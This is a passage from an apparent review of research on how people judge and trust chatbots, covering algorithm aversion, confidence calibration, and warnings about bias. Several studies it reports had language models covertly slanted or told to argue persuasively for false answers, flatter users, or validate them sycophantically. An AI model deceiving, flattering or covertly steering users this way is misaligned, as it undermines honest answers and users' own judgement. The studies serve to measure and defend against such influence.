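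Some participants blamed the training data, saying that the internet has little material about non-binary people and that the media portray them in biased ways. Unlike the general complaint, this explanation identifies the topic affected and the direction of the bias, so it could help users decide which answers to doubt. Yet participants' trust in ChatGPT's performance also fell, even though the stories gave little reason to doubt its arithmetic.

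Learning about bias can also change how people see advice they have already received. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in chatbots. After debriefing participants, the researchers had them rate the same advice again. Among 250 people who had not used the interface, the average bias rating rose from 4.30 to 5.28, and the ratings for accuracy and for being well-rounded each fell by almost a point.

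Lower ratings make sense if the chatbot was trying to manipulate the participants. These participants' general belief that AI has users' best interests at heart barely changed over the study, from 4.60 to 4.54, so most of their new doubt was about the advice itself. But among the 238 people who had used the interface, this belief fell from 4.61 to 4.18. The interface made them more critical of the advice even before the debriefing, and some of that criticism extended to AI in general.

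### Expectations that change the conversation

What users expect can affect the answers they get. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) demonstrated this with a chatbot for mental health support in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. They told some of their 310 participants that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, others that it had no motives, and the rest that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them (Zewe, *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*). Participants then talked to it for about half an hour. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

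Of the people given a positive description of the chatbot, 88% believed it, compared with 79% of those given a neutral description and only 44% of those told it was malicious. Liu suggests that the warning made people form their own opinion. People who expected a caring chatbot rated its advice as more effective, although every group used the same system.

People who believed that the chatbot cared also wrote more positively, it replied more positively, and the difference grew during the conversation. The same pattern occurred in the negative direction with people who believed that it was malicious. The effects of the descriptions were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, which makes sense if a language model's replies depend more on what the user writes. Each group therefore saw some apparent confirmation of what it had expected.

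Both chatbots are long out of date, and the study measured people's impressions, not whether they made better decisions. But the mechanism still matters for anyone who assumes that a chatbot is biased. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that building a partisan assumption into a question shifts the answer, so a user who words her questions suspiciously may change the answers she is trying to judge. If she treats those answers as independent evidence about the chatbot, she is partly measuring the effect of her own wording.

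### What people say about AI and what they do with an answer

People's perceptions of a chatbot's bias are difficult to measure. *People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) found only 15 studies of how people perceived bias and related problems in language models. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) notes that just two of those 15 studies defined their terms explicitly and none used a validated questionnaire.

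Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used chatbots for emotional support. They measured perceived bias with their own questions about whether a chatbot makes prejudiced assumptions about the user, pushes a single view of well-being, or fails to acknowledge its limits. With other perceptions held equal, people who perceived one standard deviation more bias trusted the chatbot 0.11 standard deviations less. Perceived privacy was more than four times as strongly linked to trust. The link between perceived bias and trust was significant only in Italy and Spain. It was close to zero in the two other regions, which covered Britain, the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands.

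This only weakly supports the idea that people who perceive bias trust a chatbot much less. The survey included only current users, so it left out anyone who had already quit because they thought the chatbot was biased. It also covered only one point in time, and people who distrust a chatbot for some other reason may be quicker to call it biased.

General polls are less direct evidence of what people do with an answer. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) gives results from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of respondents used chatbots, 40% thought AI would harm society, and 59% distrusted companies to manage it responsibly. Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* reports that chatbot use had risen from 33% in the summer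 of 2024, and that a quarter of adults now used chatbots daily.

AI can be widely used and still widely doubted, because the doubts were about society, companies and governments. Someone who fears what AI will do to jobs can still believe what a chatbot says about coal, and someone who welcomes the technology can still check everything it produces. People may also rely on AI without deciding to. In the same Pew survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did.

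*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested how different messages about language models affect what people believe about them and how much they rely on them. Messages that presented the models as companions made people attribute more mental capacities to them. But people relied on the models for factual information about equally whichever message they received. One possible exception is that presenting the models as machines made people rely less on answers that were inconsistent with one another.

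## Do people learn when a chatbot is unreliable?

A user who starts with the wrong idea of how a chatbot works can still learn from experience how much to trust it. To do so, she has to notice when it is wrong and then lower her trust by roughly the right amount, on the right kind of question. Researchers first studied how people adjust their trust in statistical formulas that predict a number.

### How people react to an algorithm's mistakes

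In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well students had done at a business school, using application details that a statistical model also used to make predictions. Some participants first saw the model's predictions, their own or both, alongside the real results for 15 students. Others skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own for ten more students would determine their pay.

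The model predicted the outcomes much better than people did, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.16. But participants who had seen it make predictions chose it less often than those who hadn't. The same happened when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, even though the model's errors were about half as large as theirs. Across five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's mistakes consistently lowered confidence in it, while seeing a person's larger mistakes mostly left confidence in that person unchanged. Dietvorst and colleagues called this "algorithm aversion".

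These participants learned the correct answer after each prediction, and many of them still drew the wrong conclusion. They seem to have asked whether the model made mistakes, when they should have asked whether it made more mistakes than they did.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They had 202 people guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them advice of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. The advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm that had combined their estimates. On average, participants moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The true weight was 164 pounds, so they should have moved further in both cases. People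 also preferred the algorithm's advice when they forecast the popularity of songs and the attraction between strangers. People who made forecasts for a living relied on its advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than they chose a person. People began with a good opinion of algorithms and lost it when they saw errors.

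A chatbot differs from these algorithms in ways that could make its reliability easier or harder to judge. Unlike a number on a screen, a chatbot explains its answer and replies to objections. A user can question it until it contradicts itself, but it can also persuade her to drop a sound objection. The people in the older studies did one task at a time, and many of them learned the right answer immediately. Chatbot users often ask about things they don't know, and they may never find out whether the answer was right.

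### Five conversations with an adviser

Studies of human advisers had suggested that people can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback. For instance, they can tell that someone who dates the American constitution to 1450 knows little history. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can also do this in conversations with a language model. They ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

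Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. The researchers wanted difficult questions, and students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, even a false one. In the first four conversations, it built up a track record by being right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched. Depending on the condition, participants were told the correct answer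 after every conversation or not at all.

The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. Confidence is the average confidence participants had reported in their own answer to that question, on a scale where zero means a pure guess.

| Experiment | Confidence beforehand | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
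|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In Experiment 1, 123 students received feedback, and the adviser's track record clearly affected them. But 61% still switched to an adviser's answer right after seeing it get four questions in a row wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were of their own answers. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but no feedback, and the adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as the one that had always been right.

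Those two experiments took place at different times, so their students might have differed. Experiment 3 avoided this problem by randomly choosing which of its 420 students received feedback. The last conversation was about the question that each student had most confidently answered correctly, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. With feedback, 67% followed the adviser that had been right before and 21% followed the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, 38% followed the adviser that had been right and 48% followed the one that had been wrong. The difference without feedback could be due to chance, so it does not mean that people preferred the worse adviser.

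Everyone who switched in the last conversation of Experiment 3 gave up a correct answer, but the 67% were not necessarily being foolish. In these experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose a participant knows this about herself, and four right answers out of four lead her to expect the adviser to be right five times in six. If the adviser's accuracy doesn't depend on whether she is right, the chance that it is right when the two disagree is

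(0.45 × 5/6) ÷ (0.45 × 5/6 + 0.55 × 1/6) ≈ 0.80.

A participant whose adviser has usually been right should switch to its answer, and she would be wrong only because the researchers had picked a question on which a good adviser gave bad advice. The 48% who followed a consistently wrong adviser had no good track record to justify doing so.

Experiment 4 compared AI with human advisers. All 263 decision-makers were recruited through an online service and received feedback. A perfect record helped the AI adviser a great deal but made no significant difference for human advisers. Across all five conversations, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. However, the human advisers were other participants who had to argue for whatever answer they were given, often without knowing much about the subject, and their typical message was only about a quarter as long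 as the AI's. The result therefore doesn't show that people trust an AI more than a knowledgeable person.

### Trust that starts high

In the first conversation of Jones and colleagues' Experiment 4, before the AI adviser had any track record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant rise. The researchers had expected people to distrust the adviser at first and rely on it more as it proved reliable. In Experiment 1, where participants saw the adviser's errors, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

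The comparison between 83% and 90% probably hides a small gain in trust, because the adviser argued for the right answer more often in those first conversations than in the last, which made it more convincing at the start. In a later comparison of conversations in which it was right equally often, a perfect record raised its success from 74% to 90%. Even so, most of the trust was there from the beginning, much as with the older algorithms.

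Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the adviser that was always right persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, while the one that was always wrong persuaded 53%. Afterwards, participants also estimated that the adviser that was always right had been wrong less often. But in the fifth conversation, they relied on both equally. The researchers suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

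People's trust in the adviser also didn't match their reliance on it when they got feedback. In Experiment 1, most people with the consistently wrong adviser took its advice in the last conversation, but in the survey afterwards the group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. By then they had learned whether its last answer was right, which may have affected the rating.

How well people resisted a wrong answer depended heavily on how confident they were in their own. The researchers pooled the conversations in which an adviser's track record could be separated from whether it was right this time. When participants had been 50% confident in their answer, AI advisers were about equally persuasive whether they argued for the truth or a falsehood. At 90% confidence, advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, mostly because people who were confident and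 right were harder to persuade, while people who were confident and wrong were still fairly easy to correct.

Conversation seems to have helped these confident participants. In one version of Experiment 3, the adviser stated its answer without arguing for it. This was less persuasive overall, but people were no better at resisting it when it was wrong. Discussing an answer gives people who know the subject a chance to find the flaw, but it mostly gives people who are unsure more reasons to agree.

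Participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who described themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not.

### Mistaken or misleading?

After the conversations in Experiment 1, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. For the adviser that was always wrong, the ratings averaged 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. People knew something was wrong but could not tell which explanation was right. The false statements came from the instruction, since the model could answer the questions correctly when asked to.

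If a chatbot makes ordinary mistakes, a user should check the answers that matter most to her. If it is steering her towards a particular conclusion, she should be wary of its answers on that subject, even when the arguments look good, but she can rely on it elsewhere. She can't tell from a run of errors which is happening, so she may fall back on what she already assumed. A suspicious user may then see an ordinary mistake as proof of bias, while a trusting one may excuse a real bias as a slip.

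### How far these results apply

Ordinary chatbots aren't wrong every time, and few argue for a false answer because they were told to. A chatbot that has simply made a mistake might hedge, or back down when a user objects. In the study, each question had only two possible answers, participants earned nothing for being right, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. Someone who uses the same chatbot for months has far more chances to learn.

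Experiments 1 and 2 made persuasion easy by ending with a question that participants were very unsure about. Experiment 3 corrected this, and there was less switching, but feedback had the same effect. The first three experiments also used psychology students at one American university and GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Experiment 4 used the newer GPT-5 and a broader group of adults, but gave everyone feedback. The evidence that people fail to learn without feedback therefore comes only from students talking to an older model.

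The design also kept participants from using their own knowledge to test the advisers, as people normally can with a chatbot when they know some of the answers. Each participant had been confidently right about two of the first four questions and confidently wrong about the other two. An adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong would therefore each agree with her on two questions, so she couldn't tell them apart by how often they agreed with her. The experiments are good evidence that people learn little about an adviser from its arguments alone, but they don't measure how well people judge advisers on subjects they know.

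### People's confidence and the model's own

Explanations that chatbots write without being told to mislead also do little to help readers judge whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence (the probability that it assigns to its answer), which users don't normally see.

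To measure discrimination, the researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated how often the right answer had received higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs, compared with only 59% to 60% for the confidence of people who read the models' standard explanations. If confidence is normally distributed, this corresponds to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for people. The models' internal confidence contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong that people didn't get from the explanations.

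Participants also overestimated how accurate the models were on multiple-choice questions. This is weaker evidence of over-trust than it seems, because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence. As a result, the models got only 50% and 55% of them right, and someone used to a much more accurate chatbot would naturally guess too high. The choice of questions doesn't so easily explain why people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

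Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. For one model, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Across all three models, people who read long explanations gave the right answer the higher rating in 54% of pairs. With no explanation at all, only a statement of how sure the model was, they did so in 57%, which is not a meaningful difference. (People did respond to phrases such as "I am not sure", and a later section discusses whether such phrases help.)

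On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own final answer. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. The answers they rejected were less accurate than the model's average, but rejecting them still slightly lowered participants' scores.

Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews more recent measurements and puts the same figure for models' own confidence at 70% to 85% on realistic factual questions. At that level, the confidence of right and wrong answers still overlaps a lot. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could reduce this to 5% by withholding its low-confidence answers, but it would also have to withhold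 more than half of its right answers. So even a user who could see the model's confidence would have to either accept many errors or reject many right answers.

### Carrying trust from one task to another

People have rarely seen how well a chatbot answers exactly the kind of question they are about to ask, so they generalise from how it handles other kinds. Generalising this way usually works with people, since someone who can solve differential equations can nearly always add. It is less safe with a language model, which may solve the equations but fail at something that looks easier.

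In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people judging where else a model would succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong. The examples covered 79 tasks. People's judgements were regular enough for software to predict, but they did not always match where the models actually succeeded. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

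A stronger model can do more harm than a weak one if it answers enough difficult questions to earn people's trust, and they then rely on it for something they wrongly assume it can do. People give a weak model nothing important to do because it makes so many obvious mistakes. GPT-4 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones fail less often, but their remaining failures could still do harm if they occur where people don't expect them.

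*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology on how people's trust changes as they move between tasks. 240 people worked with what looked like a single AI assistant, but the researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, and the order of the tasks varied. On every trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

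Participants carried some of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. For example, someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was right 80% of the time would start the grammar task with a rating about 12 points higher than someone who had finished at 40%. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task made no further difference.

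Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated and the AI's accuracy on one did not predict its accuracy on the next. But participants couldn't have known that. If a real chatbot does badly at one task, that is some evidence that it will do badly at another, so a sensible user would carry over part of her opinion. How much she should carry over depends on how closely the two abilities are linked, which few users know.

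Participants also changed their minds slowly within each task. Before starting, they said how much a single right or wrong answer would change their opinion of the AI. The researchers used this and Bayes' rule to calculate how far each person's opinion should move after each trial. On average, opinions moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. This benchmark relies on people's answers to hypothetical questions, which may be unreliable, though different ways of handling doubtful answers gave similar results. Slow learning matters more when a user starts out far from the truth, as people did if they expected an assistant that was good with pictures to be good at grammar.

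Biswas and colleagues cite research by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. If suspicion of political bias spreads in the same way, a user who catches a chatbot slanting an answer about immigration might start to doubt its grammar, or doubt other chatbots. A well-founded doubt about one topic would then become a general distrust, though none of these experiments tested this.

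### Fluency, warmth and intuition

Without a track record to go on, people judge an answer by how it reads, which helps only if right answers read differently from wrong ones. Length didn't distinguish them in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Fluency probably doesn't either, because a language model can write fluently about a technical subject without the knowledge a person would usually need. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they were true. References also made answers seem more trustworthy, even when the model had invented them, until people looked them up.

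Jones and colleagues used another language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations they collected. AI advisers used mathematics and general principles less often when they were defending a wrong answer, which was one clue that might have helped participants. But using mathematics made no clear difference to whether an adviser persuaded the participant. By contrast, when an adviser flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high. This is only a correlation, and flattery can't explain most of the advisers' persuasiveness, because GPT-5 flattered people far less than GPT-4.5 did and still persuaded most of them.

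A friendly manner can also lead people to accept wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was either warm or neutral in tone. It gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants were free to check the answers, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one.

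Whether people checked an answer depended more on the person than on the answer. Some participants checked every answer, including those who wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others checked none. Prior trust in chatbots partly explained the difference. Always checking catches more errors but wastes effort on correct answers, and neither habit involves judging which answers need checking.

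People who consulted another AI tool were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. This may not hold in everyday use, because the researchers chose the chatbot's wrong answers themselves. Another chatbot had no particular reason to repeat those answers, but it might repeat a mistake that both had learned from the same text.

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations. Of those who used chatbots, 68% had noticed one. Asked how such experiences affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small drop and 31% a large one. No change can be reasonable for someone who already expected errors. Some respondents (11%) said they adjusted their trust to what was at stake. Others doubted AI answers more generally. After seeing an example of a hallucination in the survey, one wrote that "every answer AI has ever given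 me makes me feel insecure".

Five percent of respondents said they had recognised hallucinations by intuition or common sense, and Ryser and colleagues recommend that users take such feelings into account. A survey can't show how well this works, because people can only report the errors they noticed. The experiments suggest that the reliability of intuition depends on knowledge of the subject. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study who were confident and right often resisted a false answer, while those in Steyvers and colleagues' study, most of whom knew little about the subjects, did only slightly better than chance. A feeling that something is wrong is therefore worth acting on mainly when the user knows the subject well. On an unfamiliar subject, the lack of such a feeling is little reason to accept an answer.

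## Does warning people of bias improve their judgement?

People learn slowly from a chatbot's mistakes and often never find out about them, which may be a reason to warn them in advance that the chatbot is biased. A warning could make the chatbot less influential, but whether this makes people's final judgements more accurate depends on whether the chatbot would have misled them or corrected their mistakes.

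### What biased systems do to people without a warning

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had 120 people estimate what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. After each estimate, they saw a computer program's answer. One program was always correct, and another gave answers about 25 points too high. While participants worked with the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their estimates rose from an average of 0.6 points too high to 2.7. Because they answered before the program did, they had absorbed its bias and were not just copying it.

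This bias was small compared with participants' random errors, and their average error stayed at about 15 points. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased program, and their bias was larger, at 5 points. Participants in the main experiment thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had changed their estimates by about the same amount.

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot showed how a bias in training data can grow before it reaches the user. Fifty people judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad on average, and they chose "more sad" 53% of the time, though the right figure was 50%. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. People who then worked with this network went from choosing "more sad" 50% of the time to 56%. The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent,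 and favouring the more common answer improved its predictions. When the researchers trained it on nearly perfect answers with the same small bias, it did not exaggerate the bias.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They then asked the chatbot for feedback and revised their budgets. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

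There is no correct budget, so these figures measure influence, not accuracy. The slanted versions also changed people's opinions on little-known topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. But on topics that liberals tend to favour, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one.

About 54% of the people who talked to a slanted version of the chatbot recognised afterwards that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that these people were influenced less than those who didn't recognise the bias, but the groups were small enough that a moderate difference could have gone undetected. People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed to shift slightly less, but the link was clear in only one analysis, of Democrats' opinions on conservative topics. The researchers say they added AI knowledge to that analysis as a control variable,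 which would show whether knowledgeable people's opinions moved differently overall, but not whether the slanted versions in particular influenced them less.

### A warning about a model that argued for the expert view

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six beliefs that the researchers classed as economic misconceptions. These included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the consensus of academic economists as persuasively as it could, without inventing evidence.

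Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools and not as the final word. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read that the data included a lot of material from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, while Democrats read a similar message about cable news, X and conservative websites. The last group read a reworded version of this warning with added facts about the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him beside either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

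The partisan warnings are a version of "It only says that because of its training data" that includes a direction. They made people harder to persuade:

| What participants saw first | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| General notice of bias | about 1.17 | about 2%, not significant |
| Partisan warning | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
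| Stronger partisan warning | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

An earlier version of *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reported that the general notice had no detectable effect, although the data don't rule out a reduction of up to about 17%. Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34.4% of those who read nothing beforehand abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger partisan warning.

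If the economists are right, the partisan warnings made people less accurate. They also slightly lowered people's general trust in chatbots and made them less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. But even with the stronger warning, the chatbots were almost three quarters as persuasive as they were without one.

To get some idea of how people resisted, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. People who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but were not clearly more dismissive. Arguing more could mean examining the evidence carefully or just defending an existing opinion. Careful examination should lead people to reject weak arguments more often than strong ones, but ChatGPT argued only for the consensus, so the experiment can't distinguish between these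 explanations.

Participants who were warned that ChatGPT was biased seem to have discounted its arguments with little regard for the direction of the bias. A Republican who supports rent control and has just read that ChatGPT leans left should find its argument against rent control more convincing than usual, because a left-leaning chatbot would be more likely to defend the policy. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings reduced persuasion even among participants like this one, whose misconception went against their own party.

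### Is the economists' consensus the right standard?

Strictly speaking, the experiment measured whether people's views moved towards those of economists. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose the six topics because they consider the expert consensus on them stable, and they ensured that the misconceptions did not all suit one party. Expert consensus is a reasonable standard for a claim such as "Tax cuts pay for themselves", which is about how tax cuts affect government revenue.

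It works less well for some of the other statements. One was that the federal government should cut its spending when it faces financial difficulties, as a household must. Economists can explain why a government's finances differ from a household's, but how much a government should spend is partly a question of values. Another began "Trade deficits are bad" and added that factories shrink and jobs leave. A participant could accept everything ChatGPT said about national wealth and still think trade deficits are bad for the towns that lose those factories.

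The researchers also relied on ChatGPT to identify the consensus on each economics topic. Someone who doubts the consensus, or ChatGPT's account of it, could argue that the warnings protected people from being too easily persuaded. This objection would undermine the conclusion that the warnings made people less accurate, but not the finding that they reduced ChatGPT's influence.

### A warning about a tool that really was slanted

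In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues. Many of them used an AI autocomplete tool that the researchers had set up to suggest phrases favouring one side. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

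In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those who saw suggestions in favour of the tests were afterwards nearly half a point more favourable to them, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

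The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier. People who wrote with the tool again moved towards its side, while people who wrote without it did not change their opinions. Some participants received a warning before they wrote and others a debriefing afterwards, but neither significantly reduced the shift. Most people who saw the slanted suggestions called the tool reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

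Dolan writes that the warning was about the tool's bias, while Scientific American describes it as warning of possible misinformation. Neither says that it told people which side the tool favoured. Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* quotes the researchers as saying they modelled the messages on those in real AI applications.

### Why the two experiments are hard to compare

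Together, these experiments might suggest that warnings weaken a truthful model's influence but do nothing against a slanted one. That would be the worst possible combination. However, the experiments differ in much more than the honesty of the AI:

| | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Williams-Ceci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Argued openly against a belief the person held | Suggested phrases for the person's own essay |
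| Its instructions | Argue for the economists' consensus | Favour one side |
| The warning | ChatGPT's training data lean towards the other party | The tool may be biased or misleading |
| What the researchers measured | Agreement with an economic claim | Opinion on a public issue |
| Effect of the warning | 23% to 28% less persuasion | No significant reduction |

The wording of the warnings alone might explain the different results. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice of bias also had no detectable effect, even though it appeared before the same conversations as the partisan warnings. The autocomplete warning seems to have been similar to that notice. People may ignore a general warning whether or not the AI is slanted, but react when told that the AI favours their political opponents.

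The format may matter too. Someone who argues with a chatbot can see that it disagrees with her and can answer back. An autocomplete suggestion looks like help with a sentence she was already writing, so she may not think of it as an argument.

The results may not conflict. A 28% reduction in a half-point shift would be only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, which an experiment that divides 1,097 people among several groups could easily miss. Finding no significant reduction is good evidence that the warning did not remove most of the tool's influence, but weaker evidence that it had no effect.

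### Telling people that a chatbot flatters them

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a warning that described the direction of a real bias. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that had been instructed to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and morally acceptable.

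One group saw no label. A second saw a banner above the chat saying only that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw the same warning with an added statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The banners stayed on screen throughout the conversation.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their rating of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither warning significantly changed how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection, because they change what people think of a chatbot more than its influence on them.

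The evidence supports this conclusion well for willingness to make amends, since the estimated effect of the strongest warning was almost exactly zero. It is less clear for people's belief that they had been right. The two warnings reduced that belief by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 0.11 by which they lowered perceived objectivity. The data are also compatible with a reduction of up to 0.20, and the researchers had decided beforehand that anything above 0.15 would matter. The warnings may therefore have had a small effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

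As in the earlier experiments on sycophancy, nobody knew who had been right in these conflicts, so the results can't show whether the warnings made anyone's judgement more accurate.

Pradhan and colleagues cite this study when they argue that models should disclose their own positions. They think disclosure would let users see a model's influence and let others measure it, though they don't expect it to remove that influence.

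### What it takes to undo an influence

According to a standard account in social psychology, people can correct for an unwanted influence on their judgement only if they realise that it has affected them, want to undo it, know its direction and rough size, and are able to adjust. Otherwise, correcting can increase their error.

A general warning does little to meet these conditions. People can believe that a tool is biased and still deny that it has affected them. Most people who used the slanted autocomplete denied that it had influenced them, and Glickman and Sharot's participants underestimated the effect of the biased program. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a related tendency, the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

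Even a user who accepts that a tool has changed her mind may not know by how much, because she can't see what she would have thought without it. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues could measure the shift because they had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, but the participants had only their current opinions to judge from.

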